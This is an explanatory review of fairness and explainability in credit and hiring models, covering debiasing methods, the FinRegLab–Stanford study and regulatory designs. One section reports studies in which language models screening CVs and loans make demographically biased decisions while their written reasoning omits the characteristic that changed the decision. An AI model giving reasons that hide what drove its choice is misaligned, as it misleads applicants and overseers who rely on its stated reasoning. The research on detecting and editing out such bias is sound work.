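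Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents the first method to list every near-best small decision tree for real datasets, so that a developer can pick one for its fairness. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) concludes that a representative sample, rather than a full list, may be enough to find a rule set that is both accurate and fair.

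Langlade and colleagues measured how much choice a developer has. They drew five samples of 500 people from each of three datasets and used an optimization program to find the scorecards with the most extreme gaps between groups. They limited the number of weights in each scorecard and how much accuracy it could lose, measuring that loss relative to the best scorecard's gain over always guessing the most common outcome.

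For the Taiwanese customers, scorecards with up to 15 weights that gave up at most 1% of this gain ranged from flagging women as likely defaulters 16 points more often than men to flagging them 6 points less often. Shorter scorecards left less choice. None with nine weights was accurate enough to meet the 1% limit, and those that met a 10% limit flagged women between 0.9 and 12.4 points more often than men.

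Langlade and colleagues infer that under these limits, discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" in this dataset, but their own figures contradict this. The 0.9 points is an average over five samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. For the spread to be that large, at least one sample must have had a nine-weight scorecard that flagged women less often than men. The gaps were also measured on the same 500 people used to build each scorecard. A program that searches for extremes will exploit chance patterns in such a small sample, so the gaps could be quite different for new customers.

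The evidence that keeping a model short can limit fairness is stronger for COMPAS, the US reoffending data. Scorecards with only five weights predicted reoffending at least 18.7 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for others, even with a 20% accuracy loss allowed. The result also depends on how fairness is measured. In US census data on income, scorecards with fewer than 20 weights always predicted high earnings less often for women than for men. But among people who really were high earners, some short scorecards identified women more reliably than men.

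### What fair decision trees cost

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) compared readable decision trees with larger, more complex models, including random forests and neural networks, that had been debiased with standard methods. The trees had at most three levels of questions and were built with a fixed limit on the gap between groups. A full three-level tree has 15 nodes, while the random forests for COMPAS had about 59,000.

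The data were 6,172 COMPAS records, 30,162 US census records and 1,000 German credit records. At the same gap between groups, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases than the readable tree, which means the tree made about 42 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions. A city like Amsterdam, which chose an interpretable model for welfare, would have to weigh those extra mistakes against the benefits of readability. For German credit, a random forest beat a two-level tree by about 6 points. For COMPAS, a neural network's advantage was about 3 points.

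The actual loss from using a simple tree may be smaller than the measured one. The program often reached its three-hour limit before it found the best three-level tree, and the census trees were trained on only 2,700 records, while the other models were trained on more than 22,000.

The trees also consistently got the gap below 5 points, which the complex models rarely did. This is probably because Jo and colleagues gave their trees a fixed limit on the gap, while the rival methods used penalties or altered the data. Readability probably had little to do with it, since equally small trees trained with a penalty didn't consistently reach such low gaps either. Near-parity can also reduce accuracy. The COMPAS trees ranged from 55% to 68% accuracy, and the low end is barely better than chance.

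### What debiasing does to explanations

Some debiasing methods can make a model harder to explain. One tool that Jo and colleagues tested removes the correlation between each feature and the protected characteristic. Suppose a bank has equally many male and female applicants, and the men earn €40,000 on average and the women €30,000. If a man and a woman both earn €35,000, full correction would record his income as €30,000 and hers as €40,000. If the bank then refused him because of low income, the reason would refer to the adjusted €30,000, not the €35,000 he earns.

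Ferry and colleagues report this problem for methods that transform the data and for some that adjust outputs. For example, if a lender randomizes decisions near its cutoff, the random draw may be the only reason it can give for a refusal. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) raises the problem for financial institutions, which must tell applicants why they were refused, and proposes a way of adjusting outputs that is designed to keep the model explainable. Reweighting the training records avoids the problem because it leaves every feature unchanged.

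Even if the features keep their meaning, a debiased model may rely on different ones. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four types of model on three datasets, with and without a constraint to equalize error rates between Black people and others. They used SHAP to rank the features by importance and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the order didn't change and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

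| Model | Urinary infections in children | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Bleeding in heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Logistic regression, the easiest of the four to read, was also the most stable. The rankings sometimes changed more for one group than for another. In the neural network for infections, for example, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the rest.

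The lowest figures should be interpreted cautiously. After debiasing, that same neural network caught about 1% of infections, down from 53%, so its feature ranking meant little. A changed ranking also isn't necessarily a worse explanation, since successful debiasing should lower the rank of any feature the model used as a proxy for race. Because debiasing can change the ranking, an organisation has to redo its explanations afterwards, especially if its model is complex.

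Credit applicants may care less about rankings than about what they could do to get approved. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as owing €2,000 less. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation on Credit Scoring*, Ma, Fabian and Lessmann (2025) used several real credit datasets to test how bias mitigation methods affect accuracy, fairness and the quality of these explanations. The methods changed the data, the training or the outputs. No method did best on all three goals. Some improved fairness but reduced accuracy or the quality of explanations, and others did the opposite. These results are preliminary, as Ma and colleagues still plan to add datasets and check how stable the trade-offs are.

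In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactual explanations for people with unfavourable predictions in four credit datasets and one income dataset. They measured how much further people in disadvantaged groups had to move than others to get a favourable result. Without debiasing, the average extra distance was 0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting raised it to 0.0121, even though it often made the predictions fairer. In the Taiwanese data, for example, reweighting a logistic regression raised the ratio of correct approvals for women to those for men from 0.73 to 0.91.

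These extra distances are small, and the measure makes them look larger. Cavus and Yardimci count any gap that favours the disadvantaged group as zero, so chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out.

They recommend another method, preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes training records near the decision boundary. It lowered the average gap in the number of features people had to change and in how far past the cutoff the suggested changes took them, but neither measure differed significantly between the debiasing methods. Preferential resampling also overcorrected on one measure of fairness. In the income data, it made the model 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to correctly identify people with high incomes when they were women as when they were men.

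The explanation tool affected the gaps more clearly than the type of model did. A tool that copied the nearest successful applicant put an extra burden on disadvantaged groups, perhaps because they have fewer successful examples nearby. One that searched for new combinations of features almost eliminated the gaps in distance and in the number of changes. A bank could give fairer advice by switching explanation tools, without changing its credit model.

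### When explanations are worse for some groups

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Suppose a simple formula used to explain a credit model reproduces the model's decisions for 95% of men but only 80% of women. One woman in five then gets an explanation for a decision the model didn't make. If she was refused credit, she may spend months fixing something that had little to do with the refusal.

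Ferry and colleagues describe two sets of experiments that found such differences. One used data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, and found that faithfulness varied significantly between groups. The other compared several aspects of explanation quality, including whether similar people get similar explanations, and often found worse results for minorities. The size of the differences depended on the model and the explanation tool, and the pattern has been shown only in particular datasets. Techniques that make explanations more robust can reduce the differences.

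Explanations can be equally faithful for two groups and still show that the model treats those groups differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income.

If group membership is not an input to the model, two applicants who differ only in group must get the same score, and any consistent explanation tool will explain both scores the same way. Any difference can then appear only between applicants who are similar but not identical, for instance because one lives in a postcode that acts as a proxy for group. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) tests credit models for such differences by matching applicants from different groups who have similar merits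 and comparing the explanations of their scores.

A model can produce fairer outputs without containing less information about the protected characteristic. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) examined debiased models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. For all but one of the debiasing methods, a second program could work out a person's gender from the model's internal data more than 95% of the time, more often than for the original model.

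## Do explanations help developers remove bias?

When a credit model rejects applicants from one group more often than another, developers traditionally use an explanation tool to find the features that contribute most to the gap, then drop those features and retrain the model. This can work if each feature carries separate information. But the features in a credit file overlap, so the model can often use a remaining feature in place of a dropped one.

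### How a dropped feature can come back

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its model refuses anyone with a serious late payment in the past year, so it refuses 10 people in group A and 30 in group B. An explanation tool correctly attributes the 20-point gap in refusal rates to late payments, so the developer drops that feature.

People who pay late also tend to be close to their credit card limit. The retrained model therefore rejects anyone who has used more than 80% of their limit. This rule rejects 32 of the 40 late payers and 10 other people.

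Suppose also that 30 of the 40 late payers would default, as would 16 of the other 160 applicants, and that card use reveals nothing more about risk. Then 25 of the 42 people refused under the new rule would default. If a mistake means refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would default, the two models compare as follows:

| Model refuses people with | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Gap | Mistakes |
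|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 30 | 20 points | 26 |
| High card use | 12 | 30 | 18 points | 38 |

Dropping the feature narrowed the gap by 2 points and added 12 mistakes. The explanation accurately described the old model, but not the new one. A model with hundreds of features has many more substitutes for a dropped feature. For example, a credit file may record payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, so dropping one leaves the other two.

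### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested this approach on real credit records. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, ran the project with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies that offer diagnostic tools took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source tools, including LIME and SHAP.

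The researchers trained the main models on 312,715 records from a US credit bureau. They searched for fairer models mainly among variants of two of these. One was a logistic regression, which added up just over 40 weighted features. The other was an XGBoost model, which combined many small decision trees and used hundreds of features. The bureau's data did not include race, so the researchers inferred whether each applicant belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

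Their two main measures of the gap were the adverse impact ratio, which compared minority applicants with everyone else, and the standardized mean difference, which doesn't depend on the lender's cutoff. The standardized mean difference is the difference between the groups' average predicted risks divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid.

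The companies first had to name the ten features that contributed most to the gap. To check the companies' answers, the researchers resampled the data until a named feature had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the gap again. For XGBoost, equalising one named feature raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random ones.

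The best tools accounted for both how closely a feature correlated with minority status and how much the model relied on it. Tools that did not account for the model's reliance usually did worse than a random pick.

This test is more favorable to explanations than the recipe is, because resampling also changes the correlated features. In the bank example, if group B were resampled to have as few late payers as group A, it would also have fewer people near their card limit. A researcher can create such a population on a computer, but a bank has to assess the people who actually apply.

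Five companies then proposed less discriminatory alternatives, and the researchers added a sixth. Two of the six dropped features, one reweighted the training records, and three used an automated search.

For XGBoost, one of the two proposals to drop features narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Reweighting changed almost nothing, perhaps because the proposal used only four different weights. Dropping features sometimes helped the logistic regression, but for that model the researchers had let a program choose replacements for the dropped features, which may explain the improvement.

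The automated searches raised the adverse impact ratio by roughly 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points. The drop in AUC means that, out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the fairer model ranked two or three more pairs in the wrong order. The next table gives approximate approval rates, and the ratios calculated from them, for the fairest XGBoost alternative from each search, assuming the lender approves everyone with a predicted default risk below 20%.

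| Model | Minority applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Automated search 1 | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Automated search 2 | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Automated search 3 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

All three alternatives exceed the 0.8 benchmark. The third result looks best, but that model approved far more people in both groups. Giving everyone a lower risk score will raise the ratio at a fixed cutoff, even if the applicants' ranking stays the same. A bank that can fund only a fixed number of loans would have to tighten the cutoff and might lose part of the gain.

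The extra approvals also included more people who would default. It's hard to say how many more, because the published error rates can't all be right. One of them falls by 23 points from about 20%, which would make it negative.

The researchers then built a second dataset, in which 28% of applicants belonged to a minority, up from 20%, and default rates were higher. Every model did worse on it, but the alternatives kept their advantage over the originals. When the companies searched again on this dataset without being told who belonged to a minority, two automated methods still found good alternatives by predicting minority status. Reducing the gap by the same amount then lowered AUC by another 1 to 2 points.

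### How far the result goes

The study shows that mechanically following an explanation is a poor way to debias a large credit model, but not that an expert with an explanation would fail. The credit bureau had hidden the meaning of many features, so nobody could fully judge which ones made sense for lending. Only two proposals for the main XGBoost model relied on dropping features, and other ways of choosing which features to drop might have done better.

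The models were also first drafts, with larger gaps than lenders would normally accept, which probably made them easier to improve. This may also explain why, surprisingly, the two simple models had larger gaps and were less accurate than the two complex ones before any debiasing. The simple models had adverse impact ratios of 0.66 and 0.68, compared with 0.73 and 0.81 for the complex ones. Blattner and colleagues warn that lenders may see different results, because they have spent decades refining their simple models.

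Later evidence also supports changing how a model is trained rather than dropping features. The mortgage project that Samad and colleagues describe used a debiasing method during training. It narrowed the racial gap in approvals and lowered borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%. However, they mention these results only briefly, and the project was their own.

### How an automated search works

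Joint optimisation uses the fairness term that developers can add during training. The program looks for the model that minimizes this sum:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts when it is added to the error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.13 and a gap of 0.20, while another has an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.12. With λ at 0.1, the first model has the lower, and therefore better, total (0.150 versus 0.152). With λ at 0.2, the second does (0.164 versus 0.170). The developer trains a new model at each of many values of λ to get a set of models along the Pareto frontier. The Stanford and FinRegLab researchers built their search this way, using the standardized mean difference as the gap.

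Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula for the gap with a second model, the adversary. In the usual version, the adversary predicts each applicant's group from the lending model's scores, and the training program penalizes the lending model when those predictions are accurate. Both models improve over many rounds, until the lending model's scores predict default reasonably well but do little to help the adversary predict an applicant's group. One company combined this technique with joint optimisation.

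The remaining method did not directly use group membership during training. It built many models with different features and settings, and a separate compliance team could then measure the gap in each and choose one.

In the bank example, if a developer removes late payments as a feature, the program can still rely on card use. A search that penalizes the gap itself discourages reliance on both features and favors others that predict default with less difference between the groups. Nobody needs to know in advance which features cause the gap.

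### Why the result can be harder to justify

A lender that follows the traditional method can tell a regulator that it dropped a feature because it widened the gap and added little accuracy. Joint optimisation may slightly change the influence of hundreds of features, with no separate reason for each change. US regulators have traditionally asked whether each feature has an understandable relationship to creditworthiness, and showing that the changes together narrowed the gap doesn't answer that question.

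Lenders also worry about using group membership in training, even if the finished model does not use it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some lenders avoided joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing for fear of committing disparate treatment. Others had become comfortable letting their compliance teams run the search, as long as the developers of the original model never used the group data. These findings predate a new US lending rule in 2026.

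Lenders also had no official standard for how much accuracy to give up, or for what to do if an alternative model helps one minority and harms another. One suggestion was to count any fairer model as a less discriminatory alternative if its accuracy falls within the range that the lender already accepts when it validates its models.

Explanation tools can't fully resolve the problem, because they rank single features and may miss combinations. A model might assign much more risk to late mortgage payments when the borrower owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. Some such combinations could act as proxies for race even if no single feature looks suspicious. FinRegLab responds that a learning program doesn't pick features as a pretext for discrimination, as a person might, so it may make more sense to judge the model by its effects. This reasonably answers an accusation of intent, but a refused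 applicant still has a right to specific reasons.

### What a language model's stated reasons leave out

Some employers use language models to screen CVs. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain every decision to developers. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals discrimination.

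Researchers took about 110 real information technology CVs and gave each one names that signalled different races and sexes. They then asked several models whether to interview the candidate and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference.

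Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had another language model review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs for which changing only the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Its reasoning never mentioned the signal in those cases either.

Asking a model to reason doesn't reliably reduce bias. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, it eliminated the racial gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently improved on the ordinary prompt. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs written for Singapore and found that asking for a rationale made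 some of them more biased. In that study, the models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men over Malay and Indian women, so bias doesn't always run in the direction seen in the US tests.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a more useful way to find hidden biases, which relies on experiments:

1. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions.
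2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether the characteristic shifts its decisions in one direction.
4. If so, another model checks the cases where the decision changed. The bias counts as hidden if the reasoning cites the characteristic in no more than 30% of them.

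The study covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. For one pair of applications that differed only in religion, the model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

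Stated reasons are sometimes more informative than this. Spanish ability appeared too often in the reasoning of six of the seven models to count as a hidden bias in hiring. Some of the hidden biases may be very small or absent, since the 95% confidence intervals for a third of them include zero. Still, a developer who only reads the reasoning will miss biases that a controlled change to the application can reveal.

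### Editing a model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the models' activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They ran texts that signaled different races through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

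As the model reads a CV, the edit moves its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages −2 and the other averages 6, the midpoint is 2. A CV at position 5 moves down by 3 and one at −1 moves up by 3, so both end up at 2. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The edit applies to every layer of the model and every piece of the text.

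In the realistic tests, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the CVs contained no racially distinctive names but mentioned a college with mostly Black students, such as Morehouse. The edit worked on CVs even though Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from short synthetic texts.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that set the position along each direction to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

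The edited models also received the anti-bias instructions, so the main comparison shows how much editing adds to prompting, not how well editing works alone. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and usually left out a detailed job description.

The larger obstacle is access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that this kind of editing requires the weights, so an employer that uses a closed model through the provider's interface has few options besides prompting. The provider could make the edit, but the employer would have to trust the provider or test the results.

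*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) further supports internal methods. It tested activation steering, which also changes activations while the model runs, on bias against African American English. Steering achieved the best result on every bias measure in all six models, beating a method that required retraining. But the main measures concerned how the models handle the dialect, so the result may not apply to decisions about people.

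### When understanding a model helps to repair it

Removing a single clue fails in both hiring and lending because other clues remain. A CV without a name may still mention Morehouse College, and a credit file without late payments still shows high card use. The internal edit probably works better because it changes something that many clues feed into, so the developer doesn't have to find them all. A diagnosis is most useful when it identifies a common cause that the developer can change.

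Explanations may also be more useful for small models. In another test, Blattner and colleagues changed only the ten features that each tool had identified, adjusting their values in minority applicants' favour. For the logistic regression, the standardized mean difference fell from 0.57 to 0.05 on average. For XGBoost, it fell only to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio got worse. But in a small neural network, changing ten random features narrowed the gap more than changing the identified ones, so some of the success with small models comes from changing a large share of their features.

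Sometimes the common cause is in the training data. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after the later stage of training that shapes their behaviour, and traced most of these effects to that stage.

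The study found that in Olmo-3, whose training data are public, the safety examples from this stage advocated equality for disabled people 40% less often than racial equality. The same stage shifted the model's internal representation of disability in a less favourable direction than those of race and gender. Adding better examples about disability is an obvious fix to try, but the study doesn't test it, and a pattern in one family of models can't prove that the missing examples caused the penalty.

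Developers also need to check any repair against actual decisions, because bias in a model's internals may not match bias in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an internal signal of expertise that changed hiring decisions when researchers altered it. The signal differed between demographic groups, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly. The difference in the signal could be an early warning of bias that would appear in other settings, or it could have no practical effect. A weaker signal after an edit is also not proof that the edit worked. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing too little of a characteristic can create a false sense of protection. An edit aimed at race and gender also may not remove bias against disabled candidates, so the developer would have to test for that separately.

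## Should a regulator demand a readable model, an explanation or an audit of results?

A bank that debiases its own credit model decides how far to go. A regulator may want a smaller gap between groups than the bank would choose, but it usually knows much less about the model. The regulator could allow only models simple enough to read, allow any model but set conditions on its explanation, or audit the results afterward.

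Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared demanding a readable model with demanding an explanation, using an economic model of a regulator and a lender.

### What the regulator can see

The lender wants scores that predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but it also dislikes a gap between groups, so it tries to minimize this sum:

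prediction error + λ × (average score of the majority − average score of the minority)

As in joint optimisation, λ sets how much the gap counts.

The lender's model may use hundreds of features, too many for the regulator to follow. The regulator therefore sees only an explanation, which here means a linear regression that summarizes the model's scores using a few features. It can use this explanation as a rule:

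1. The regulator picks a few features and sets the weight that each must have in the regression.
2. The lender builds any model it likes, as long as a regression of its scores on those features gives the required weights.

The regulator then controls the part of the score that the chosen features account for, and the lender controls the rest. Or the regulator can limit the lender to a short formula with only a few features. Because the regulator can read the whole formula, it can in effect dictate it.

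The explanation rule avoids one problem with dropping features. If a bank replaces late payments with card use in its scoring model, people who pay late will still get worse scores. A regression of the new scores on late payments shows this, even though the model no longer uses that feature.

### When each rule wins

Suppose a clean payment record raises an applicant's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points and a long credit history raises it by 10. Half of all applicants have a clean record, half have a long history, and having one doesn't make the other more likely. Minority applicants have clean records as often as others but long histories less often, so the regulator wants history to count for less than 10 points. The regulator can follow only one feature at a time.

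The best simple model uses only the payment record and ignores history. If the regulator allows any model but asks for an explanation based on the payment record, the lender will count history at the full 10 points. The table shows the average squared distance between the scores and the regulator's ideal, so lower is better.

| Rule | Regulator wants history to count for 8 points | Regulator wants history to count for 4 points |
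|---|---|---|
| Simple model with payment record only | 16 | 4 |
| Any model, explanation covers payment record | 1 | 9 |
| Any model, explanation covers history | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the regulator wants history to count for 4 points and the lender counts it for 10, half of the applicants score 3 points too high and the other half 3 points too low, a squared error of 9. Ignoring history would be better than counting it for 10 points in this case, but much worse if the regulator wanted it to count for 8.

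Blattner, Nelson and Spiess proved a general version of this. Let f be the most accurate model and f\* the regulator's ideal. A complex model with an explanation is better for the regulator than a simple model if

unexplained part of (f − f\*) < unexplained part of f\*

The unexplained part is the mean squared error left after the best regression on the permitted features. The explanation rule is better when the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to summarize than the regulator's ideal model. The simple model is better when the disagreement is large and hard to summarize, or when a short formula is close to the ideal model.

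The bottom row of the table does best because its explanation covers the feature that the two sides disagree about. Many explanation tools instead aim to summarize a model's overall behaviour, which here would mean choosing the payment record. For a regulator concerned about a gap between groups, the disagreement has a simple form:

f\* = f − λ/(2q(1 − q)) × (g − q)

Here q is the majority's share of all applicants and g is its share among applicants with the same features. If q is 80% and λ is 0.032, the multiplier is 0.1. If half of the applicants with a given set of features belong to the majority (g = 50%), the regulator would raise their scores by 3 points. If 90% do, it would lower their scores by 1 point. Only g varies between applicants, so the best features for the explanation are those that predict group membership, not those that predict repayment.

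Sometimes the two sides agree on the right score for every applicant and differ only in which applicants matter most to them. With enough data, a complex model can satisfy both sides by scoring every applicant correctly. A simple model has to compromise between applicants, so in this case requiring a simple model creates a conflict between the two sides.

### The test on credit data

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the rules on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 features. The models predicted whether people who opened a credit card in 2012 would default within two years. The simple models and the explanations each used five features, and the lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The last column below is calculated from the paper's error figures.

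| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no rule | 4.55 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Simple model, lender's version | 1.79 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple model, regulator's version | 1.00 | 3.5 | 12% |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.87 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 21% |

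Both explanation rules gave a smaller approval gap and better predictions than either simple model. The general explanation relied mostly on past late payments and debt collections. The targeted one included signs of access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. In the unregulated model's explanation, a higher limit went with a lower predicted risk of default, but under the regulator's weights it went with a slightly higher risk.

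The gap of almost zero applies only at the 85% cutoff. Average scores still differed by 4 points, slightly more than under the regulator's own simple model, so a lender with a different cutoff could have a larger gap.

The rule also made the lender's predictions much less accurate. With the targeted explanation, the complex model predicted no better than a standard commercial credit score alone. That score also predicted better than both five-feature models, which suggests that they were a weak comparison. A linear formula with all 518 features explained 26% of the variation, nearly as much as the complex model without a rule. Most of the accuracy lost by using a simple model in this test was therefore due to the small number of features rather than the linear formula. However, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess report that their conclusions held when they allowed more features.

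Targeting the explanation matters less when the features that predict repayment also capture the disagreement. In a second test, the regulator worried about recession defaults rather than bias. Complex models with explanations again did better than simple ones, but the targeted explanation was only slightly better than the general one.

The regulator in these tests is unusually well informed. It knows as much about the applicants as the lender does, can calculate its own ideal model and knows which applicants belong to a minority. A regulator without that information might set the wrong weights, but it could more easily enforce a ban on complex models.

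### The trouble with judging only results

A regulator could avoid these calculations by punishing lenders whose results are bad. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) explain in *Regulating Algorithms* that this can backfire because results depend partly on things a lender doesn't control, such as who applies and how the economy performs.

Their example concerns risky lending, but the reasoning also applies to bias. A lender chooses between a risky model and a cautious one. Three times out of four, its training data suggest a good outlook, with a one-in-three chance of a downturn. The rest of the time, a downturn is certain. The lender always prefers the risky model, while the regulator prefers it only when the outlook is good. The numbers below are average payoffs on an invented scale.

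| Rule | Regulator | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Only the cautious model allowed | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for bad results | 2 | 2.5 |
| Check of the model before use | 2.75 minus the cost of a check | 3.75 |
| Check only after bad results | 2.75 minus a quarter of that cost | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty works no better than a ban. The lender chooses the cautious model even when the outlook is good, because it could be punished for an unlucky downturn. The regulator can avoid this by checking the model and judging whether the lender's choice was reasonable given what the lender knew at the time.

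Checking a system only after bad results appear is cheaper, but some people will already have been harmed. Under US disparate impact law, a gap in results similarly triggers the inquiry, and the company must then show a business justification for the policy that caused it.

Gillis and colleagues also describe cases where cruder rules make sense. Auditing results alone may be enough if future applicants closely resemble those in the training data and the regulator can impose effective penalties. Restrictions on features or model types are useful when inspecting models would cost too much, or when the regulator objects to particular features.

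### Testing every lender on the same applicants

Suppose two banks use the same model, which approves 80% of applicants with strong credit files and 40% of those with weak ones. At both banks, 75% of majority applicants have strong files, so 70% get approved. At the first bank, half of minority applicants have strong files, so 60% get approved. The second bank has just opened branches in poorer areas, so only a quarter of its minority applicants have strong files and 50% get approved. The adverse impact ratio is 0.86 at the first bank and 0.71 at the second. The second bank fails the four-fifths test because its new branches reached more minority applicants with weak files.

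Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, propose testing lenders' pricing models in a controlled setting before the lenders use them. A regulator could do this as follows:

1. Assemble a set of applicant records, including each person's group, that the lenders have not seen.
2. Run every lender's model on the same records.
3. Compare the prices or approvals between groups, and then compare the lenders.

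The two banks in the example would get identical results. The regulator could also change the mix of applicants to see how a model would behave in a recession or in a new region. Spiess told Stanford Graduate School of Business that this would not work for human decision-makers, because nobody could be sure they would act the same way in other cases.

Gillis and Spiess demonstrated the approach with records of mortgage applications in Boston in 1990. The records didn't include defaults, so the researchers simulated them, and their figures illustrate the method rather than the mortgage market. In the simulation, removing features such as race did little to narrow the gap in prices and could widen it.

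The choice of applicants affects the test's result, so the regulator should publish how it chose them. Approval rates and prices are easy to compare, but comparing error rates requires knowing who would have repaid. The test also covers only the model, so it can't detect bias that loan officers add when they overrule the model.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

An explanation gives evidence about features, a test on chosen applicants gives evidence about how the model treats particular people, and results by group give evidence about the whole process, including the loan officers. The next table compares results and explanations with direct access, which here means that an auditor can run the model and examine the data behind it.

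| Question | Results by group | Explanation | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did one group get fewer loans in practice? | Yes | No | Only with records of final decisions |
| Would the model treat both groups alike if the same people applied to every bank? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Which features contribute to the gap? | No | Often, but imperfectly | Yes, by experiment |
| Could another model do as well with a smaller gap? | No | No | Yes, by training alternatives |
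| What could a refused applicant change? | No | Yes | Yes |

Results by group are the easiest evidence to publish, and New York's published hiring audits rely on them. But they can't be used to distinguish between models that produce the same results for different reasons, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two imaginary lenders. They also can't show whether a lender overlooked a less discriminatory alternative.

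Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least query access, the ability to submit cases of their choice and see the model's output without the company revealing its code or training data. The auditor can use the same test on different types of model, repeat it easily and run it before launch. If two applications differ only in sex and get different scores, the auditor also knows that the model caused the difference.

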